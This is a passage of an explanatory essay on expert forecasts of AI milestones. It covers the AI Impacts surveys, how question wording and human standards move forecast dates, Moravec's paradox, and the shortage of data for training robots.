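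Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, is the best example of the difference. The 2016 respondents were 90% sure that machines would be able to beat the best human players by the time of the gradings. Alexander found that machines still could not, making this the only task whose outcome fell outside the respondents' 90% range. Levermore thought the main reason was that no laboratory had seriously tried. There was a regular competition for Angry Birds programs, though, and according to *Atari early* the competition's website cited the survey as pressure to do better.

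The same doubt applies to laundry. Levermore guessed that top laboratories would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of four tasks (Angry Birds, laundry, an Atari task and a Go task) if they had set out to do them a year earlier. This was a quick guess, and he put little weight on it. If he was even roughly right, some milestones were judged "not met" because laboratories didn't find them worth pursuing.

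Nobody has the job of resolving the survey's questions, so the graders argued about them in comment threads. These are some of the tasks on which they disagreed:

- **Writing a sorting algorithm in Python.** The survey supposes that the system is "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected to counting language models, which had seen sorting code in training. Levermore took "given" to mean what the system receives after training, and counted the task as met.
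- **StarCraft.** DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, but the task requires winning at least half of games against the best, using only video of the screen. Levermore first marked this as met and then changed his mind. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and thought that an unrestricted version could probably have beaten anyone.
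- **A high-school history essay.** Alexander counted this as met in 2023. Levermore did not, because he could find no public case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT getting high marks, and one teacher had given two such essays 9 out of 20 or less. He accepted a later example from Microsoft's Bing chatbot but left it out because it came after his cut-off date. Including it would have worsened the respondents' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.
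- **Atari games.** *Atari early* treated one of the Atari forecasts as resolved ahead of its 2026 date. Alexander's later tables list both Atari tasks as unmet.

A forecaster can avoid some of these arguments by making dated predictions and scoring them on a schedule. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions in 2018 and scores it every January. Unlike the survey milestones, his predictions are judged regularly, but he judges them himself.

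### Forecasts for tasks already done

The 2022 respondents made much less accurate forecasts than the 2016 respondents. By Alexander's count, AI had achieved nine of the 32 tasks by 2023, and the 2022 respondents had expected all nine to take longer. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon.

Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three of the judges Alexander mentions agreed that this satisfied the poker milestone. The 2022 respondents forecast it for 2027. They forecast image grouping and the Python task for 2025, although Alexander dates both to 2021.

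Alexander used the respondents' own median answers, so this result does not come from the fitted curves described earlier, which cannot put a milestone in the past. Respondents could answer zero, and a few did. Others may have assumed that a survey would not include something machines could already do, and so interpreted the question as asking about something harder.

Alexander tested that excuse with tasks that had not been achieved when the survey closed. ChatGPT appeared about three months later, and the judges ruled that it satisfied five more milestones. The respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years, about the same as the other tasks. The order in which they expected tasks to be achieved had almost no relationship to which ones were achieved, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. Angry Birds, the task they expected first, was still unbeaten.

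Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for a typical task moved three years later, halfway between the zero expected if respondents had kept to fixed calendar dates and the six expected if they had always given the same number of years. If so, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because they said "about six years" for tasks that happened to take about that long. The 2022 respondents gave much the same answer for tasks that took a few months.

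That explanation could apply to robots as well as to writing, which is a reason not to conclude much from forecasts that keep putting the laundry milestone about five years away. It also makes it harder to treat the good score from 2016 as proof that researchers understood which kinds of task were difficult.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that a different group of experts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. Benchmark results are less open to dispute than the survey's milestones. However, most benchmarks test what software can do on a computer, so the finding does not show that experts also underestimate progress in robotics.

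The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus's predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple rule that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Alexander reports that Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may have been harder, or Metaculus users may know less about AI than about other subjects.

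Individual forecasters also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, including whether they would be able to buy a robot to do their laundry (*AI forecasting retrospective*, 2025). He asked for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. For a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain any one result. He found the same overconfidence on every question before any of the answers were known.

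## How the wording of a milestone moves its date

The laundry milestone in the AI Impacts surveys requires a machine to match the median clothing store employee, while the Putnam milestone requires it to match the best human entrants. The date a researcher gives for each therefore depends on how skilled that person is as well as how hard the activity is for machines. Some of the gap between the forecast dates for laundry and mathematics comes from this difference in the human standard.

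### Which people the machine has to match

The full task descriptions in the paper by Grace and colleagues set very different standards. Translation has to be about as good as that of a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, and only for most types of text and most popular languages. The robot in the 5 km race has to beat the fastest runners. LEGO assembly and house wiring have no human benchmark or time limit, so a robot that took a month to do either could pass.

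If high standards were the main reason for late dates, tasks that pit machines against the best people should come late in the 2023 results. Twelve of the 39 tasks have a standard that is clearly at one end or the other:

| Who the machine must match or beat | Tasks, with their place among the 39 in 2023 | Average place |
|---|---|---|
| The best people | Angry Birds (3), World Series of Poker (5), StarCraft (13), Putnam (30), 5 km race (31), Go with limited practice (32) | 19 |
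| Ordinary workers, amateurs or novices | Speech transcription (7), translation (9), half of all Atari games (17), one-shot recognition (21), laundry (24), an unfamiliar computer game (25) | 17 |

The two averages are almost the same, but comparing them is a poor test of how the standard affects the date, because people who write milestones usually pick a standard that leaves the outcome in doubt. Machines were already strong at poker in 2016, so there was little point in asking when they would beat novices. If high standards tend to go with activities that are easy for machines, the effects of the standard and the activity on the date will partly cancel out.

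In two pairs of tasks where the activity is more nearly the same, the task with the higher standard has the later date. Ordinary translation ranks 9th, while translating a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts ranks 27th. Beating novices at half of all Atari games ranks 17th, and beating professional game testers at all of them ranks 22nd.

Neither pair differs only in the human standard, however. The machine translating the new language has only one bilingual document to learn from, and the machine compared with the Atari novices gets only 20 minutes of practice. The professional Atari task also requires success at every game, which may matter more than the skill of the testers. Similarly, "any set" could be a harder condition in the LEGO task than a time limit.

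### Laundry and the Putnam with their standards exchanged

Suppose that AI Impacts had written each of these milestones at both levels:

| Activity | Ordinary standard | Top standard |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee (in the survey) | Fold as well and as fast as the best human folders |
| Putnam | Perform as well as the median human entrant | Perform as well as the best human entrants (in the survey) |

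A machine that folds laundry as well as the best folders also folds it as well as the median employee, so a consistent respondent cannot give the harder task an earlier date. For the same reason, a Putnam task that only required matching the median contestant could not have a later date than the one in the survey. Swapping the two standards could therefore only move laundry later and the Putnam earlier, though either date might stay the same.

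In 2023 the laundry date came before the mathematics date, but the two 50% years were less than ten years apart. Exchanging the wording of the two milestones could easily reverse their order. Mathematics would then come before housework, as many readers expect, even though no researcher had changed their mind about either.

How far each date would move depends on how much more work it takes to get a machine from ordinary to excellent performance. For laundry, it may not take much. Once a robot can pick up, flatten and fold any garment at the pace of a shop employee, making it faster is probably a smaller problem than the ones already solved. Most of the change would probably come from the Putnam, which is so difficult that many entrants solve one problem or none. Matching the median entrant is therefore far easier than matching the winners.

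The race shows that a high standard can delay a physical milestone too. A robot that jogs round a city course without falling can already handle kerbs, corners and balance. To meet the survey's milestone, it must also outrun the world's best athletes, which is largely a problem of power and speed. The race's late place is therefore not a judgement about walking robots in general.

### Tasks and occupations

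The dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers come from questions about whole occupations, and a machine has to handle every task in an occupation before it can do the job. If a job consists of ten independent tasks and each has a 90% chance of being feasible by some year, the chance that all ten are feasible by then is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Real tasks are not independent, since a better robot hand would help with many of them at once, so the true chance is higher. But the need to handle every task still makes an occupation's date later than the dates for most of its tasks.

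The 2023 results contain one fairly direct example. Laundry folding is 24th among the tasks, while the date for the retail salesperson comes after all 33 tasks that respondents expected within ten years. A salesperson in a clothes shop folds clothes but also has to deal with customers, stock and payments.

The occupation questions also require the machine to be cheaper than a person, which most of the task questions do not. This probably delays the dates for physical work more than those for desk work, since each extra robot has to be built and maintained, while a program can be copied. So the gap between the dates for a surgeon and a mathematics contest reflects the type of question as well as the activity.

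### Two questions about nearly the same event

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from the two broadest milestones, HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation). In the 2023 survey, the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although reaching HLMI should also mean reaching FAOL if occupations consist of tasks. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio. The gap between the two was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, then fell to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

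The method of combining the answers did not create this gap. Adamczewski published the median raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

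The median respondent gave FAOL a smaller chance within 50 years than the median respondent in the other group gave HLMI within 20.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to exist for generations before full automation. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts," and offer three possible explanations. The gap may be a pure framing effect, in which two descriptions of one event produce different answers. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Or other differences between the two sets of questions may be responsible. In the 2024 survey, the researchers again found the size of the gap unclear and suggested that definitions and wording contribute, Portfolio reports.

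One of those other differences is that the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science goes on undisturbed, but a rough calculation suggests that this cannot be the main cause of the gap. The combined HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047, while Adamczewski's reconstruction of the FAOL forecast does not reach 20% until 2051. Suppose that a major disruption would rule out full automation entirely, the assumption most favourable to this explanation. To account for the gap, the chance of avoiding disruption until 2047 would have to be below 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. Respondents would have to think that something will probably derail human science within 24 years, which is hard to believe of people who were mostly forecasting steady progress.

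The order of the questions may better explain the difference. Before answering the FAOL question, people in that group had already named and dated a job they expected to be among the last to go, so a consistent answer could not be earlier than that date. People in the HLMI group had no such job in mind. Some may have pictured a generally clever machine without considering all the tasks it would have to do, including physical work such as plumbing.

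There is only weak evidence that the gap between HLMI and FAOL reflects a difference between reasoning and physical work, with "every task" making people think of desk work and "every occupation" making them think of manual trades. When the FAOL group named jobs likely to be automated last, they named computing and science far more often than any building or repair trade.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's instruction is to "think feasibility, not adoption". If professional analysts can read the term that way, a researcher hurrying through a questionnaire of about 16 minutes could too. But this misreading would affect both groups to some extent, because the HLMI question contains the same instruction.

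A third way of asking gave an estimate close to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the rate each person reported, the median time remaining would be 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only mildly supports the earlier date, since reaching human level in one research area is a much smaller achievement than automating every task.

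### Reading a single date literally

Taken literally, the 2023 forecasts imply that in 2047 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, but that they will not be able to do a surgeon's job until after 2053, or an AI researcher's job until even later.

The problem remains even though different groups gave these dates. A consistent person would never give HLMI a higher chance than surgery by any given year, because HLMI includes surgery. If everyone were consistent, the averaged curves would be too, apart from sampling error and small distortions from curve fitting. With 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, sampling error is far too small to explain a 69-year gap. At least some respondents must therefore understand the questions differently from how the definitions read, or would contradict themselves if asked both.

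The answers might be easier to reconcile if an occupation included something beyond its tasks, such as a patient's trust in a human doctor, but respondents were supposed to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. The unsolved mathematics problem, which respondents dated three years after HLMI, is weaker evidence of inconsistency. The three-year gap could easily be noise, and the mathematics question did not include the assumption that science continues undisturbed.

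The claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" reflects answers to only one question. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely than the FAOL date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that its headline figure "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers. Adamczewski proposes pooling the two sets of answers, which gives a 50% year of 2073 using his preferred method, though he is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. Pooling stops people from choosing the date they like, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups and may not be what either of them believes.

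Forecast dates are safer to compare when the questions share a format. Grace and colleagues warn that they asked about tasks, occupations and the two general milestones in different ways, which may have influenced the answers. Comparing the dates for laundry and LEGO is reasonable because both are tasks, but comparing laundry with surgeon is much less so because surgeon is an occupation.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

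The same description gets different dates depending on whether respondents supply years or probabilities. Half of the respondents to the 2023 survey gave a year for each fixed probability, and they put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the half who gave a probability for each fixed year.

This difference can be large, as it was for the retail salesperson question. In the half of the sample that received fixed years, the median answer gave the job a 50% chance of being automatable by 2043. In the half that received fixed probabilities, about 85% of people gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance.

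The surveys do not show why. Perhaps a list of 10, 20 and 50 years makes 50 years seem a normal distance to think about, and discourages people from giving a high probability at 10 years. The last fixed year is 40 years away for HLMI and 50 for everything else, a discrepancy that AI Impacts introduced by accident in an earlier survey and kept for consistency. If a later final year leads people to give later dates, this discrepancy would make FAOL look slightly further off. But it cannot explain much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which is also large among people who saw no fixed years.

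This framing alone should not make physical tasks look later than reasoning tasks, or earlier. AI Impacts randomly assigned equal numbers of respondents to the two versions and kept each person on the same version throughout. Each task's combined date therefore reflects roughly the same mix of versions, and changing that mix would mainly shift all the dates together.

Forecasts for different tasks would not necessarily shift by the same number of years. If asking about fixed years doubles every forecast wait, a task 5 years away moves to 10 and a task 15 years away moves to 30. The tasks stay in the same order, but the gap between them grows from 10 years to 20. The effect may also be stronger for one kind of task, perhaps because people find it harder to picture progress in robotics than in software. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check this by ranking the tasks separately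 for each half of the sample.

### How much wording could explain

Some changes of wording matter less. AI Impacts notes that four different questions about human extinction and similarly bad outcomes all had median answers of 5% or 10% in 2023. The effect of wording has to be measured for each question, and nobody has measured how it affects the gap between forecasts for different kinds of task.

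The existing results set rough limits on how much the wording and standards of the questions can explain. A difference in standards could account for the whole gap between laundry and the Putnam in 2023, or even hide a gap in the other direction. The HLMI and FAOL results mean that a gap of several decades between a task and an occupation could come largely from the questions. But a difference in standards cannot explain why the date for surgeons is so much later than the date for truck drivers, and the date for AI researchers later still, because the same respondents dated all four occupations using the same wording and standard.

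An experiment to separate the two causes would give each activity more than one standard and assign the versions at random. Write D for the 50% year. The published comparison between laundry and the Putnam splits into two parts:

D(Putnam, best) − D(laundry, median) = [D(Putnam, best) − D(Putnam, median)] + [D(Putnam, median) − D(laundry, median)]

The difference between the forecasts for mathematics and laundry folding combines the effect of the standard with the difference between the activities when both have an ordinary standard. AI Impacts has measured only the total. A question about folding laundry at the top standard would show whether the difference between the activities changes when both standards are high. It might, because the distance from median to best performance is probably much greater in mathematics than in folding.

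One pair of activities would not be enough to draw conclusions about physical and reasoning tasks in general. Two activities of each kind (physical, perceptual and reasoning), each at two standards, would make twelve versions. If as many people responded as in 2023 and each answered four questions, every version would receive around 900 answers, compared with about 250 per task in the actual survey. No respondent should see both versions of an activity, because the difference between them would reveal the purpose.

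HLMI and FAOL need a separate test. Only some respondents would date the four occupations before answering either question, and half the versions of each question would include the assumption that science continues undisturbed. A final group could answer both questions on one page. If their dates for HLMI and FAOL were close together, most of the 56-to-104-year gap would come from asking the two questions separately.

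## Why skills that come easily to people are hard for machines

The forecast date for a milestone depends partly on its wording, but also on how hard the activity is to automate. The best-known account of which activities are harder is Moravec's paradox, which holds that skills people find effortless, such as seeing and grasping, are hard for machines, while some that people find hard are easy for machines. Commentators often cite it to explain why robots lag behind chatbots, but it fits the survey forecasts much less well because they give an early date for laundry.

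### Moravec's two arguments

The paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that making them see and move as well as a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. In the same passage, reprinted in *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024), he said he thought that in the early 1970s some people who had written successful reasoning programs blamed the poor results in robotics on the intellects of those working on it.

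*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes early results in reasoning and robotics. By 1965, programs could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year university students. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Chess showed the same difference two decades later. Carnegie Mellon had built computers that played at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, but a robot to find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

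Moravec attributed this difference to evolution. Animals have competed for about a billion years to act quickly on incomplete information, and natural selection has shaped large parts of the brain for seeing and moving. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", supported by older abilities that work unconsciously. People therefore overlook the work involved in seeing because everyone does it without trying, and they overrate human skill at chess because, before computers, they could compare themselves only with each other. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that humans in general are bad at chess and that Magnus Carlsen is merely much better than most.

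Moravec's other argument was about computing power. He compared robot vision programs with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because both detect edges and movement. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) allowed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. At ten million detections a second, that comes to a billion instructions a second, the same figure he gave in 1991. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave ten trillion operations a second in 1991 and a hundred trillion in 1998.

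A desktop computer in 1991 could do about a million calculations per second. Moravec estimated that such machines were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, roughly equal to them at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. He assumed that computing power would grow a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, closing the gap of ten million to one between the brain and a desktop computer would take about 47 years (20 × 7/3), which fits his forecast that hardware would match the brain in less than fifty.

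Moravec also predicted when robots would arrive. He expected the first general-purpose models, between 2000 and 2010, to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals, and later generations to learn, then imagine their actions in advance, then reason. No such household robot had appeared by 2010. The necessary computing hardware now exists, if Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) is right. The essay, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar in raw power to one H100, a chip used in AI data centres. Yet Penn Engineering's *Physical Learning for Robotics* (2025) describes robots as unable to match even a toddler's dexterity, so computing power was evidently not the only thing missing.

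### Folding one towel

Suppose a robot has to take a towel from a heap and fold it. The job divides roughly like this:

| Step | Perception | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Find a corner | Tell a hem from a fold, which can look the same from above | Move the cloth so that the camera can see its hidden side |
| Lift it | Judge whether the gripper holds one layer or several | Grip firmly without dragging the rest of the heap along |
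| Spread it out | Follow the towel's shape as it swings | Choose movements that will leave it flat |
| Fold it | Notice an edge slipping or a corner missing its mark | Tighten the grip or change direction before the error grows |

Perception and control overlap when a robot handles a towel, because it sometimes has to move the towel to see it properly. It also has to estimate the towel's current shape to predict how pulling one corner will bend the rest.

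Cloth makes that prediction difficult. A wooden block takes three numbers to describe where it is and three more to describe how it is turned. A fairly coarse model of a towel, with a grid of 20 by 20 points, needs three numbers for each point, or 1,200 in total. Cloth hardly stretches, so the points can't move independently, but a towel can still bunch up in far more ways than a programmer could list.

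The robot also has little time to correct itself. If its gripper holds the last centimetre of a towel's hem and the cloth starts sliding at 10 centimetres a second, the towel slips free in a tenth of a second. The sensor, the computer and the motor must all respond within that time. A program looking for a proof loses nothing by pausing. A robot can give itself more time by moving slowly, but the survey's laundry milestone requires it to work as fast as a clothing store employee.

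Some physical skills involve less uncertainty. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that humanoid robots capable of backflips still struggled with stairs or with picking up a glass of water. A likely reason is that a backflip mostly involves the robot's own body, which its makers have measured, while a glass's weight, wetness and distance from the table's edge are harder to predict. The survey's 5 km race probably involves more uncertainty than a backflip but less than picking up a glass.

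### How machines learned to recognise things

Moravec treated perception and movement as one hard problem. Machines have since become far better at recognising speech and objects, but have improved more slowly at handling objects.

Early vision programs used hand-written rules to find lines, shapes and shading, and speech programs used explicit models of each language's sounds. Deep learning replaced most of those rules with examples. Engineers give a many-layered neural network a labelled photograph, compare its output with the label, and adjust the network's connections slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with many photographs, or with many recordings paired with transcripts. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) notes that attempts to approximate human categorisation began to succeed only after researchers moved from rules to networks of this kind.

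The breakthrough in object recognition came around 2012. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, researchers had established most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s but were not yet running them on graphics chips, which later made the necessary computation practical. Moravec knew about neural networks, but in 1991 he listed them among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then bogged down on real problems.

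This history counts against the evolutionary explanation. The advance in object recognition came about ten years before ChatGPT, even though animals recognised objects long before anyone wrote a sentence. If older skills were always harder to automate, machines should have become fluent writers first. Moravec's argument from computing power fits better, since faster chips were part of the reason for the breakthrough in object recognition. That breakthrough can't be credited to data alone, because large labelled collections and suitable chips became available at about the same time.

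Evolution also helped machines learn old skills, because engineers copied some of its solutions. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the successful systems didn't learn from raw signals. Speech engineers first cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Vision engineers used convolutional networks, which apply the same detectors across the whole picture and so can recognise a cat in the corner as well as in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version of that design on research into the brains of cats and monkeys.

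### Selected examples and missing dates

Narayanan mainly objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image. They also tend to avoid tasks that neither can do, such as predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered script, so the tasks they do discuss are mostly ones on which people and machines differ.

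An invented example shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 400, human difficulty and machine difficulty are uncorrelated. Suppose researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which the two differ, but only 10 from each of the other two groups. Among the tasks they discuss, the correlation is (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / 110², or about −0.82, so Moravec's paradox would look like a general rule.

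Real researchers may not choose their examples so selectively, and Narayanan gives no count of tasks to show that they do. His objection does not settle whether the paradox holds, but it means that a list of striking cases cannot establish it. The pattern is uneven even within a single category, such as games. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's observation that some games people find easy are much harder for AI than Go.

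He also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs Moravec admired, such as one that planned how to stack blocks, worked in closed domains, where the rules and relevant facts were given in advance. Reasoning about law or medicine also takes common sense, which people acquire without effort. Moravec himself noted that programs lacked it, writing in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. The Putnam is a closed task because each problem contains everything a contestant needs to be told. Running a machine-learning study is much more open, so rapid progress on the Putnam may not carry over to it.

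A more basic limitation for forecasters is that the paradox gives no dates. Moravec had to derive his from estimates of computing power. Before 2012, people cited computer vision as a skill that was hard for machines, and afterwards they stopped. AI as Normal Technology warns that the same could happen with robotics, and that anyone who assumes advances there are far off is taking "false comfort" from the paradox.

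### Evolution or a lack of data

A shortage of examples to learn from explains many of the same facts. The two explanations come apart when an old skill has plenty of data or a recent one has very little:

| | Plenty of examples | Few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Old skill | Recognising objects: rapid progress from about 2012 | Handling objects: still short of a toddler in 2025 |
| Recent skill | Writing prose: fluent by the early 2020s | Reading an undeciphered script: almost no progress |

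In this table, progress depends on the data rather than the age of the skill. But the table has only four hand-picked cases, the kind of selection Narayanan criticizes, and a lost script is hard to decipher for reasons besides a shortage of text.

Gurevich and Blass quote an estimate by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data as a language model trains on. The model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the visual cortex. Erdil, however, says that AI systems use much more data than the brain does. The disagreement is partly about what to count. LeCun's total includes a great deal of repetition, because most of what a child sees in one moment is nearly identical to what it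 saw the moment before. A language model also encounters far more words than any child. But a child sees what works and what fails when it tries things with its own hands, and text does not supply that experience.

Erdil keeps the evolutionary explanation but argues that evolution provided a good way of learning rather than finished skills. If the brain has about 100 trillion connections and each stores one byte, it holds 100 terabytes. The human genome holds several hundred megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth as much, so it cannot contain Moravec's billion years of experience as finished skills. It can specify how the brain is laid out and how it learns, but each child still has to learn to grasp things. On this view, evolution explains why a child needs so little practice, while a machine with a worse way of learning needs more data.

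Erdil also adds a condition to Moravec's account. To be hard for machines, a skill must be old and must also have mattered greatly for survival or reproduction. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil suggests that it came under little evolutionary pressure until recently, because being good at communicating is of little use when everyone else is bad at it. The added condition explains this exception but makes the theory harder to refute, since no one can directly measure how much pressure a skill was under.

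As a substitute measure, Erdil uses the gap between ordinary and excellent performers with the same amount of training. If evolution has heavily optimised a skill, nearly everyone should be good at it, and so people wrongly take it to be easy. Ability in mathematical research varies enormously from person to person, which Erdil takes as a reason to expect machines to master it sooner. He treats the gap as one signal among several and calls the whole picture speculative.

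### Whether a robot needs touch

Brooks thinks humanoid robots are being trained on the wrong kind of data. In his September 2025 essay he criticised companies such as Figure and Tesla for trying to teach dexterity from videos of people using their hands. Engineers have long known how to record and replay sound and pictures, but they have no comparable technology for touch. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has decades of experience as well as a commercial interest in the question, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to answer investors who prefer humanoids.

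His evidence comes mostly from human physiology. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors sensitive to light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slip, while sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

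But she did light it. Her eyes and the remaining sensation in her hand made up for the numb fingertips, though it took her about 21 seconds longer. One woman's two attempts show that touch makes delicate work faster, but not whether a machine could manage without it.

Brooks's argument about touch applies more to LEGO than to laundry, because folding towels may not need much touch. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts by opening and closing a simple gripper, with a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres, and can see whether it is holding the cloth. LEGO requires more precision. The studs on a standard brick are 8 millimetres apart, so an error of 1 to 3 centimetres would put a brick between one and four studs out of place. The robot must also press each brick down hard enough to lock it without breaking the model.

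To push robots beyond handling towels, Holson proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of fifteen household tasks that an eight-year-old can do. The tasks include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. About three months later, Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robots with neural networks, tried its models on the tasks and published the results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Holson told Scientific American that it was "wild" to see almost all of them done so soon. He said that the company's robots had no force sensing, and that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers.

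That is good evidence that robots don't need a human sense of touch for ordinary housework, but weaker evidence that they have human dexterity. The company tested its own robots, and Koetsier notes in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here’s Why* that it took some shortcuts, such as using a wooden block in place of dog droppings. A block keeps its shape when gripped, so the substitution removed much of the difficulty.

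### Whether forecasters used the paradox

The survey dates are little evidence that AI researchers ranked tasks as the paradox would suggest. The 2016 forecasts put housework long before outstanding mathematics, which looks more like a ranking by the talent a person would need. By 2023 the date for laundry was later and the dates for mathematics were earlier. Both changes fit the paradox, but most of the tasks at the end of the list were still in mathematics and research.

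In predictions published in the same month as the 2024 survey, Erdil expects AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, before it takes over the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The 2023 respondents instead expected machines to replace surgeons before AI researchers. The two forecasts rest on different ideas of what is difficult, though they don't conflict outright, because a researcher's whole job includes more than its abstract parts.

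Respondents could accept Moravec's paradox and still forecast an early date for laundry folding, because folding may demand less dexterity than most housework. Deep learning had suddenly improved computer vision only four years before the 2016 survey, and some respondents may have expected robots to improve just as suddenly. The laundry and Putnam forecasts are also hard to compare because the two tasks use different standards of human performance.

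For physical tasks done by hand, the order of the 2023 forecasts looks sensible. Laundry came first, then LEGO, then house wiring, and each task plausibly needs more precision and force control than the one before. But three tasks would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

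## How the shortage of robot data delays physical tasks

The web was full of writing, photographs and recorded speech long before AI companies trained neural networks on them. People had made this material for each other, and the companies could copy it at little cost. Nobody had a similar reason to record how hard a hand squeezes a wet glass, or how far each arm joint turns when someone folds a towel. A company that wants such recordings has to make them, usually in real time, with its own equipment and staff. If this shortage is what holds robots back, the dates of physical milestones depend on how fast the recordings accumulate, which forecasters can try to estimate.

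### What a robot model learns from

Many robotics companies train vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Training often starts from a model that already connects pictures with words. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind built RT-2 this way, training such a model further on a mix of web material and robot recordings. The web material helps a robot tell a sock from a towel, but it contains no robot movements.

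The movements come from recordings of earlier attempts. For a humanoid robot, *Robotics Teams Are Rebuilding the Data Stack from Scratch* describes training examples that work roughly like this:

1. The software picks one instant from a recording, such as the moment before a gripper closes on a collar.
2. The model receives the pictures from three cameras at that instant, the positions and speeds of more than 30 joints, the state of the grippers and an instruction.
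3. It predicts the robot's next movements, often for 50 to 100 time steps.
4. The software compares the prediction with what happened in the recording and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

A common measure of the difference between recorded movements a* and predicted movements â is ‖a* − â‖². Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics sends 50 commands a second to its motors, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*, so 50 to 100 commands cover one or two seconds.

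An ordinary web video contains images but no joint positions or motor commands. Software trained on it therefore has nothing to compare its predicted movements with, unless someone first works out the actual movements from the images.

### Where the recordings come from

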